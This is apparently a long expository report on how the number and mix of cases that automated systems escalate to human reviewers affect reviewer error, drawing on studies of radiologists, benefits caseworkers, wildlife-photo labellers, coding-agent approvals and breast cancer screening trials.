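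A quota for each participant dealt with a different threat, where one participant floods the queue. In the simulation, the quota raised the number of ordinary drafts that approvers handled from 3,340 to 7,116, but it didn't increase the number of participants the pool could serve.

### Load that keeps growing

A review desk with enough staff today may not have enough in a few years. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) models this problem for institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit material and AI makes submissions cheaper to produce. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

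Naito defines load as the number of items multiplied by the review time per item. If load grows by a constant percentage each year while hiring adds a constant number of reviewers, load must eventually exceed capacity. Suppose the benefits office's load starts at 100 hours a day and grows by 10% a year. Without hiring, the desk reaches its limit of 112 hours a day after 1.2 years. Hiring one caseworker a year delays this to about three years.

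Naito argues for slowing the growth of load, because extra capacity delays overload by less when growth is faster. At 30% growth, doubling capacity delays it by only 2.6 years. But an office that starts with little spare capacity may do better to hire first. Doubling the benefits office's staff would postpone overload from 1.2 years to 8.5, while halving growth to 5% would postpone it only to 2.3. By Naito's formula, halving the growth rate delays overload more than doubling capacity does only if the office starts with at least about twice the capacity it needs.

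Naito proposes capping the total hours that reviewers work on submissions and making people who submit unusually many or long documents wait before their extra submissions join the queue. The cap protects reviewers from overload however many cases arrive, but it doesn't limit the backlog. Naito proves that if demand keeps growing by a constant percentage, the institution can keep the backlog bounded only by admitting an ever smaller share of that demand.

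In simulations with assumed growth rates and effects, the proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving review capacity alone. This advantage disappeared in most simulations if the effect on load wore off within about six years. Making heavy users wait may be reasonable for companies that file hundreds of patents. It is less suitable for a benefits office, because most applicants apply only once and may need the money for rent.

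## How the number and mix of escalated cases affect reviewers' errors

Moving the thresholds changes the number and mix of cases reviewers receive, and either change can affect how often reviewers are wrong. Any change in their error rate also changes system error, which is automated error weighted by coverage plus reviewer error weighted by the escalation rate.

Suppose the benefits office buys a better classifier. At an escalation rate of 12%, it gets 1% of its decisions wrong and staff get 10% of theirs wrong. The office then widens the indeterminate band until 20% of applications go to staff, and both error rates fall.

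| Wrong decisions per 10,000 applications | 12% escalated | 20% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| By the machine | 1% of 8,800 = 88 | 0.7% of 8,000 = 56 |
| By staff | 10% of 1,200 = 120 | 8% of 2,000 = 160 |
| Total | 208 | 216 |

The office now makes eight more wrong decisions a day, although the machine and the staff both have lower error rates than before. The increase comes from the 800 applications that moved from the machine to the staff. The machine got 32 of them wrong (4%), and the staff get 40 wrong (5%). The staff's error rate fell only because these applications are easier than the ones they already had.

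The same totals could also have resulted if staff got only 32 of the added applications wrong, no more than the machine, but the extra work caused eight more mistakes on the original 1,200. To find out which happened, the office would have to compare staff's errors on the same kind of application before and after the change.

In general, widening the band reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

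added cases × (machine's error rate on them − reviewers' error rate on them) > cases already escalated × rise in reviewers' error rate on those

If staff were wrong on 3% of the 800 added applications, they would prevent eight mistakes. That gain would be cancelled if their error rate on the other 1,200 rose from 10% to 10.7%. A model with a fixed human decision-maker, such as the one Madras and colleagues used, assumes that no such rise occurs.

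### Rare targets

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. They did this slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours.

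| | About 1% with cancer, in the clinic | 50% with cancer, in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in missed cancers was not. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. When targets are rare, people seem to demand more evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner.

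The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their decisions would not lead to any patient being called back, which could have made them more willing to flag a doubtful image. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They add that varying prevalence within a single setting is impractical, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of healthy mammograms.

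A wider indeterminate band makes targets rarer among the reviewed cases because it adds cases that the machine scored with fairly high confidence. In the office's original mix of scores, 520 of the 1,200 applicants whom staff review are ineligible, or 43%. If staff also reviewed the 2,000 applicants who score 0.97, of whom 60 are ineligible, the share would fall to 18%. If staff miss 12% of ineligible applicants at first, they catch 458 of the 520. If the miss rate rose to 21% with the wider band, they would catch 458 of the 580, so the 2,000 extra reviews would not increase the number caught. The 21% is only an illustration, since Evans and colleagues compared much more extreme levels of prevalence.

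There may be an inexpensive remedy. Evans and colleagues note that, in laboratory experiments, showing people a burst of images with many targets can reduce the effect in the search that follows. An office that plants known errors in its reviewers' queue to check their attention could test whether those errors also keep reviewers alert.

### Lists with many positive cases

Automation can also raise prevalence, because a system that decides the clear negatives itself leaves reviewers a list with a higher share of positive cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied such a list of 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital's screening programme, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists read them without AI and, six weeks later, with it. As in Swedish screening,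 two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flagged it, two of them decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

| Reading | Cancers found, of 379 | Healthy women recalled, of 379 | Share of all decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) | 20% |
| Study, without AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) | 26% |
| Study, with AI | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) | 20% |

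On the list where half the women had cancer, the radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers had, but recalled 118 more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues didn't tell the radiologists how common cancer was, but suggest that they gradually noticed and became more willing to recall women. It may also have contributed that the original readers were different people and could see each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported.

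A single reviewer error rate is a misleading measure of this change. The radiologists did worse by the error rate in the last column, but they did better if a missed cancer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an unnecessary recall. An office that changes the mix of cases should therefore track wrong payments and wrong refusals separately, because staff may be making fewer of one and more of the other.

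Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, raise a similar concern about software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. The remaining list would hold more complex and subtle cases, which could tire radiologists and lead to mistakes. Regularly seeing normal X-rays also helps radiologists stay confident about calling an image normal, so their threshold for doing so might shift without that exposure. Nash and colleagues argue for both effects but do not measure either.

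The change in prevalence might be modest. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software set to catch over 99% of abnormal X-rays could clear only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. Suppose 40% of X-rays are abnormal and the software clears half of the normal ones. The share of abnormal X-rays on the radiologists' list then rises from 40% to about 57%, far less than the rise from 1% to 50%. The change in difficulty could matter more, because the software couldn't distinguish the remaining normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Nash and colleagues suggest taking more frequent breaks and adding randomly selected normal X-rays to the list. Those random cases would also serve as an audit of the software.

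### Cases that are hard for everyone

Reviewers may make more mistakes on escalated cases than on ordinary ones even if their behaviour doesn't change. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured accuracy on photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Their model's task was to detect whether each photograph contained an animal, and it deferred the roughly 1% that scored between two thresholds.

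Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time on the photographs used to set those thresholds. Bondi and colleagues then recruited 198 people online and showed them 80 deferred photographs. Without any message about the model, they were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different people and the experimenters had picked the 80 photographs so that the model was right about exactly half of them. Still, an organisation that used ordinary photographs to estimate reviewers' error rate on deferred ones would have got a figure that was far too low.

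The participants also struggled with the same photographs as the model. When they couldn't see its prediction, they were right about 66.3% of the photographs that it classified correctly and 50.5% of those that it got wrong, which is about what they would have scored by guessing. A distant animal in long grass is hard for anyone to see, and the participants couldn't take a second photograph. A caseworker can ask for a missing payslip, so these figures probably apply best to reviewers who have only the information the model had.

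### Telling reviewers that the machine deferred

The same experiment tested what reviewers should be told about the model. Each participant saw some photographs with a message that the model had deferred, some with its prediction, some with both and some with neither. The right-hand column is approximate because it is calculated from the published averages.

| Share of answers that were right | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
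|---|---|---|
| No message about deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Message that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The message about deferral helped, perhaps because people looked harder at a photograph they knew to be difficult. Bondi and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't record how long people took. Showing the model's prediction did harm through anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. When participants saw only the prediction, a correct one raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People followed the model most when they were least sure of themselves. They also agreed with most of its correct answers without seeing them, so the wrong ones had more room to influence them.

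Whether to show the prediction therefore depends on how often it is right about escalated cases. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing it would help once the model was right about more than 63% of them (8.7 divided by the sum of 8.7 and 5.1). The benefits office's original classifier would have classified 70% of its escalated applications correctly, so showing its predictions might raise caseworkers' accuracy by about a percentage point. That gain is small, and showing the predictions would also make caseworkers' answers less independent of the classifier's.

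Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also observed anchoring among specialists. Their AI flagged few healthy women, and the radiologists' balance of false alarms and missed cancers moved closer to the AI's when they used it. With its score and markings on the screen, they withdrew 168 flags they had raised six weeks earlier and added only six. Of the withdrawn flags, 111 were on healthy women and 57 on women with cancer. The radiologists withdrew flags more readily when the signs in the image were faint. No group read the mammograms twice without AI, so some of these changes might have happened on any second reading, but chance alone is unlikely to have made them so one-sided.

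Telling reviewers that the system has deferred to them can itself have side effects. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. Half of them saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the system's wrong predictions and a few of its correct ones.

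| Decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still left out more needed ones than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't one. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. The rate of omitted treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points higher among those who had, though the study was too small to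 compare these groups reliably.

Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with those cases. Jabbour and colleagues randomized clinicians only between the conditions in the other two columns, which differ in unneeded treatments but hardly at all in omitted ones.

A difference in what the model deferred helps reconcile the two experiments. In the Serengeti experiment, it deferred the whole question, while in the hospital cases it deferred one question about a patient and answered others. A caseworker who sees "residence confirmed, income confirmed" and nothing definite about savings is in a position more like the clinicians', and may assume that the savings are fine. A label such as "savings not checked" might prevent this, though neither experiment tested such wording or told reviewers why the model had deferred.

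### Detection over a reading session

The number of cases matters if reviewers get worse as they work through them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They first noticed it in Second World War radar operators, who missed more signals as a half-hour watch went on. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) looked for it in radiology by reanalysing five sets of readings from earlier experiments. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that readers found, and specificity is the share of normal images they correctly cleared. The table shows the change from the start of a session to the end, in percentage points for sensitivity and specificity. Changes in bold are too large to be easily explained by chance.

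| Session | Sensitivity | Specificity | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | **+15** | **+8** | **−16%** |
| 50 mammograms | −7 | +7 | **−23%** |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 | **+27** | **−18%** |
| 100 chest X-rays | **−8** | +5 | not recorded |
| 100 chest CT scans | **−41** | +3 | **−9%** |

Readers improved on both measures in the shortest sessions, but in the longer ones they became less likely to report an abnormality. This shift was an improvement for the bone X-rays, because readers raised fewer false alarms and missed hardly any more fractures. The CT result is alarming because readers lost 41 points of sensitivity and gained almost nothing in return. But they had to view those scans at a fixed speed, and such time pressure is known to worsen the vigilance decrement.

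None of the original experiments was designed to study this question, and at least 41% of the images in each were abnormal. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that the effects could be larger in practice, where abnormal images are rare, or could disappear if readers were merely adapting to a test. They had no data from ordinary clinical work to determine which.

Results from other measurements are mixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, so the later readings produced more false alarms, the opposite of the pattern within a session. It also cites a study of trainee radiologists whose performance declined over each working day, partly recovered after a midday break and recovered less towards the end of the week. An office could reasonably conclude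 that long sessions are risky, but it couldn't use these studies to estimate how much worse its own staff would be after 50 files.

### What an approval rate can't show

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate, so a high rate alone doesn't show the reflexive approval that Reid and colleagues warn about. Suppose a coding agent requests permission for each of 1,000 commands, 20 of which are harmful.

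| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is always right | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Catches half of the harmful requests | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Refuses 2% at random without reading | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 98% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who refuses at random have the same approval rate. When most escalations are false alarms, as they are whenever problems are rare, a low approval rate would be more worrying than a high one. Similarly, a doctor who overrides most medication alerts may already know about the drug interactions and be monitoring her patients for them, and a count of overrides doesn't distinguish her from a colleague who never reads the alerts. A content moderator who leaves up most of the posts that a filter flags may be correcting a bad filter.

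Speed does not prove carelessness either. The readers of 27 mammograms were 16% faster by the end of the session and also more accurate. Better evidence of carelessness would be a falling detection rate for planted errors, or equal approval rates for risky and trivial requests.

### Simulated fatigue

Several research groups have built fatigue into the rule that decides which cases to escalate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, call their method FALCON. They assume that a reviewer warms up over the first few cases and then tires. If *n* is the number of cases reviewed so far, accuracy is

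start + (peak − start) × (n/a)², while n is at most a

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − b))), after that

Here *a* is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, *b* is the midpoint of the decline, and *k* sets its steepness. One of their example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, starts at 90% accuracy and reaches 100% after five cases. It falls to about 96% after 20 and 73% after 60, then levels off at 70%.

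FALCON decides whether to send each image for review based on the image and how many the reviewer has already judged. It learns by trial and error when a review now is worth the accuracy the reviewer will lose later. On four sets of images, its accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best rival method. In tests on one set of images, with each method trained for the simulated reviewer it would face, FALCON led by 0.8 points when the reviewer barely tired and by 5.0 points when the reviewer tired rapidly. With the reviewer who barely tired, dividing the work between person and machine was no better than leaving everything to one of them.

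These tests used a simulated reviewer rather than people. It was as likely to be wrong about an easy image as a hard one, every image added the same amount of fatigue, and it took no breaks within a session. As a check against real behaviour, Zhang and colleagues used a curve from a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe that study more cautiously. They report a trend towards more missed cancers, and a statistical analysis that showed only that performance varied over the session.

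*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* takes a more realistic approach to reviewers. Its method learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session, rather than assuming a particular curve, and adjusts when recent answers turn out right or wrong. One test used accuracy curves from three people who had labelled small photographs of animals and vehicles. The method raised system accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points compared with one that ignored time. Replaying the three people's actual answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with only 200 answers from each person, the last gain could be due to chance.

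The gains came mostly from knowing the usual pattern. Hiding all information about whether the reviewer's recent answers were right lowered performance by at most 0.4 points. In a second test, on chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the measured decline in trainee radiologists' performance to make differences between methods visible, so the size of the gain there doesn't predict the gain in practice. Nobody has yet tried the method with reviewers at work.

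If the system stops sending a reviewer cases because she seems tired, it gets no new evidence of her accuracy and won't detect when she has recovered. Managers could also use the records to monitor individual staff, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* recommends forbidding.

### A best escalation rate below 100%

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes the most direct claim that review can go too far, based on another simulation. It used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or a block. A language model or a fixed rule gave each action a risk score, and a simulated person reviewed those above a threshold. The reviewer made no errors until the number of reviews reached a set capacity. After that, each further review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

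| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. He also measured how much three reviewers agreed about which actions were risky, but these reviewers were personas played by a language model, so their agreement isn't evidence about people.

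In the model, reviewing an action never makes the outcome of that action worse, because even an exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of dangerous actions, while automatic approval stops none. All the harm falls on later actions, because they reach a more tired reviewer. The right-hand side of the inequality near the start of this section represents this harm.

The best escalation rate therefore depends on staffing. If five fresh people, each with a capacity of 25, shared the 125 actions, they would catch every dangerous one, and the best rate in the model would be 100%. The figures of 64% and 72% describe one person working through a long list without a break, so they are not targets for a real office.

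### Measured and modelled links

The claim that more review can make a system worse depends on several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People do badly on cases that the machine finds hard | Measured by Bondi and colleagues on one kind of image |
| People miss more when targets are rarer | Measured by Evans and colleagues, but the setting changed along with prevalence |
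| People miss more late in a long session | Measured by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues in two of five sets of test readings |
| People make more mistakes per case when a system escalates more | Modelled by Zhang and colleagues and Turan |
| Above some escalation rate, total errors rise | Arithmetic shows that it can happen; only simulations show it happening |

The claim can be true without fatigue. In the example with 208 and 216 wrong decisions, staff only have to do slightly worse than the machine on the added applications. An office can check whether they do by having staff decide a sample of applications just outside its band and comparing their errors with the machine's.

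The version with fatigue has weaker support. A proper test would assign real reviewers at random to a higher or lower escalation rate, give both groups the same core set of cases, and compare their errors on that set. None of these experiments did this. Even if such a test confirmed the effect, shorter sessions or more staff would address it without returning doubtful cases to the machine. Reducing the escalation rate makes most sense for an office that can do neither.

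### When competent reviewers disagree

All of these error rates depend on how each study determined the right answer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a cancer registry, which doesn't depend on any reader's opinion. But a cancer diagnosed two years after a mammogram may not have been visible on it, so some of the "missed" cancers were impossible to find. Evans and colleagues avoided most of this problem by including only cancers that a radiologist could see on the image, at least in hindsight. The two studies' miss rates therefore can't be compared directly.

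Other studies use agreement as a substitute for truth. For two of their sets of medical images, Zhang and colleagues took the majority view of several specialists as the correct answer, so a specialist who dissented counted as wrong even if she had noticed something the others missed. Nash and colleagues point out that there is no standard definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. Some studies count harmless signs of age or old disease as abnormal, and others don't. Changing the definition would change every reader's error rate, even if what they saw in the images stayed the same.

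Majority labels also favour the machine. Suppose 60% of competent caseworkers would approve a type of application and 40% would refuse it, each group for good reasons. If the office treats the majority view as correct, a machine that always approves these applications counts as right every time, while caseworkers count as right 60% of the time. The office might conclude that it should stop escalating these applications. That would make its decisions more consistent, which has some value, but it wouldn't correct any mistakes.

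Disagreement among competent caseworkers limits how low measured reviewer error can go. Suppose they would split evenly on 120 of the office's 1,200 escalated applications. Whichever answer the office treats as correct, about 60 of its caseworkers' decisions on those applications will count as errors, half of the 120 errors in the opening example. Training and rest won't reduce that number. A change in who set the reference answers could easily produce a difference of eight wrong decisions a day, like the one between 208 and 216.

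The office would learn more by having two people independently decide a sample of escalated cases and reporting the disputed ones separately. With the 120 disputed applications set aside, staff would be wrong on 60 of the other 1,080, or 5.6%. Better evidence, shorter sessions or a different escalation rate might prevent those errors, but the office needs a clearer rule for the disputed applications.

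## Evidence from breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening provides the best field evidence on what happens when software sorts cases by confidence. Screening programmes read very large numbers of similar images and record every decision, and a biopsy or later diagnosis usually shows whether a reading was correct. When two caseworkers disagree about an application, by contrast, nobody may ever find out who was right.

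### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. In Germany, if either finds something suspicious, both discuss the images with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or MRI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of 461,818 German women. For every 1,000 women screened, radiologists discussed about 118 cases at a conference and recalled 42 women. About 10 had a biopsy, and 6 had cancer.

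An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Radiologists overlooked some of these on the images, while others were too small to see or hadn't yet formed. Doctors usually find them after a woman notices symptoms, so a programme needs about two years to count the cancers it missed.

### Decision referral

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called decision referral, in which software scores each mammography examination and compares the score with two thresholds. The software labels examinations below the lower threshold "confidently normal" and those above the upper threshold "confidently suspicious". A radiologist reads the rest as usual.

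Leibig and colleagues chose the thresholds from error rates instead of costs. Using past examinations, they set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of healthy women scored below it. They then simulated the method on 82,851 other examinations, from two screening sites whose images they had not used to train the software. The last two rows of the table use other pairs of thresholds.

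| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Normal examinations that the software clears by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Software, with a single threshold | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral (97% and 98%) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral (99% and 98%) | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
| Decision referral (95% and 99%) | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

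The software was worse than a radiologist on both measures when it had to answer yes or no for every examination. But when it could leave roughly a third of the examinations to a radiologist, the two together did better than either alone. Software that is not accurate enough to replace a person can therefore still be useful for the cases it can classify with high confidence.

The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer. It also included only cancers that the original double reading had found, so it could not show how the software scored interval cancers. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

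### PRAIM

In the PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues tested Vara's software in everyday use with 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged the most clearly unsuspicious examinations as "normal" in a radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it had a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without help, and if she called them unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the area in question. She could then change her answer or keep it. This limits anchoring, because she forms her own view before she sees the alert.

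The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, triggered the safety net for 1.5% and left the other 41.7% unclassified. Radiologists also read every examination tagged normal, so the software decided none by itself and its coverage was zero. If it had decided all but the unclassified examinations, its escalation rate would have been 41.7%, which is high.

Eisemann and colleagues compared 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software with 201,079 women for whom neither did. The figures below are adjusted for differences between the groups.

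| Result | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Detection was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The small fall in recalls could be due to chance, but the data make a rise of more than about 2% unlikely. Screening with the software found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, a growth confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Part of the gain may therefore be overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment for a disease that would never have done harm. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to find out.

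Radiologists received 2,233 safety-net alerts about examinations they had just called unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077 and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts issued. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

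Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the software group, about one in 7,700. In the comparison group they found 25 among 107,164, or about one in 4,300. The tag may have made radiologists less watchful, but they sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus conference in both groups, which suggests they were still checking them. With so few cancers, chance or differences between the groups could also explain the lower rate in the software group.

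### Reading times and a model of full automation

The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Averages are more useful for planning, because a few long readings take up much of the day. The average was 39 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds for all others.

At those averages, a programme that stopped reading the normal examinations would cut its readings by 57% but its reading time by only 43%, and its average reading would lengthen from 51 seconds to 67. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't time radiologists who worked without the software, so PRAIM doesn't show whether the software made radiologists faster overall.

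Eisemann and colleagues modelled a scenario, which they call "fictitious", in which nobody reads the examinations that the software classed as normal. Readings would fall by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would be 16.7% higher than without the software. The model assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations exactly as before. However, cancer would be more than twice as common among those examinations, at 14.2 per 1,000 instead of 6.2, so the prevalence effect could change how readily radiologists recall women. The model also leaves out cancers in the normal group that both the software and the radiologists missed.

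### How radiologists' choices affected PRAIM

In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to open each examination in Vara's viewer, so examinations were not assigned to groups at random. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before choosing. Some used Vara's viewer for all the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once, and colleagues at a consensus conference could not easily see notes made in a different program. As a result, the comparison group contained more of the suspicious examinations.

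Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each examination's pair of radiologists was to use the viewer, given the software's tag, and gave the most weight to examinations for which either choice was about equally likely. The adjustment mattered a great deal, because before it recall was 44.5 per 1,000 with the software and 38.4 without it, which made the software group look clearly worse. As a check, they applied the method to a comparison in which the software could have had no effect. The difference in detection was only 0.8%, though with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

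Weighting can correct only for recorded differences, and the records wouldn't show whether a radiologist had glanced at the images before choosing a viewer. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of 26 studies, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) rate the certainty of evidence from PRAIM and similar studies as very low. They also find it suspicious that these studies report an average gain in detection of 22%, compared with 13% in three prospective trials. However, the only one of the three trials that assigned women at random found a gain of 29%, which makes that comparison less convincing.

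### MASAI

That trial was MASAI, in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading supported by software. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images from examinations scored 8 or higher.

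MASAI therefore used confidence to decide how many people should read an examination. A second meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), lists this approach separately from decision referral because a radiologist read every examination. The programme normally recalled the 1% of women with the highest risk, but even then a radiologist could overrule the software if it had raised an obvious false alarm.

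| Result | With the software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to show that the interval cancer rate would be no more than 20% higher with the software. It succeeded narrowly, since the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with the software, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The result is good evidence that one radiologist with this software misses few, if any, more cancers than two without it, but much weaker evidence that one radiologist with it misses fewer.

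The rise in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, so sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Lund University describes most of them as small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which makes overdiagnosis less of a worry than it is for growths confined to the ducts.

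### How the threshold sets the workload

MASAI reduced the number of screen readings by 44%. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. If the other 10% had two, 100 women would need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, which is close to the actual figure. If the researchers had used the same software and images but sent the top 30% to two radiologists, the reduction would have been 35%.

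Ciurescu and colleagues decline to average the savings reported in different studies, which range from 38% to 63%. They call the saving "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". Leibig and colleagues' simulation supports this, since moving the lower threshold changed the share of normal examinations that the software cleared from 44.5% to 73.8%. A programme can compare products fairly by how many cancers each one misses at the same saving.

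The effect on workload also depends on the rest of the workflow. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed 17 ways of using one product on the examinations of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Human readings rose by 6% when the software worked only as an extra reader, and fell by up to 44% when it replaced the second radiologist wherever it agreed with the first. In the main workflow, the saving was 31% if one person settled each extra case that the software raised, but 19% if three people did. De Vries and colleagues simulated the workflows that reduced readings, and they note that this assumes workload does not affect radiologists' performance.

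A threshold that suits one clinic may fail in another. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK programme in which the vendor's recommended threshold produced a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration cut the rate to 13.0%. The rate then roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

### A million Norwegian examinations

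PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) could include them because it used examinations from 2004 to 2021. The researchers ran a later version of Vara's software on these images and counted how many cancers it would have classified as negative at four cut-offs. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 had appeared as interval cancers.

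| Examinations called negative | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) |
| Lowest-scored 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) |
| Lowest-scored 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) |
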